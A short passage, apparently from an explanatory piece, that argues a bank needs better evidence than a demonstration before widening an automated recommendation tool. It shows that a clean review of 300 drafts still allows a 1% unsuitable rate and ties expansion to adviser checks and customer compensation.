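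The bank would also need better evidence than a good demonstration. If advisers review 300 draft recommendations and find none unsuitable, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. The first audit found 360 fund recommendations a week, so three or four of them would be unsuitable at that rate. The bank should widen the label only if an adviser can catch most of those before customers see them, and if it will compensate customers who follow the ones the adviser misses.
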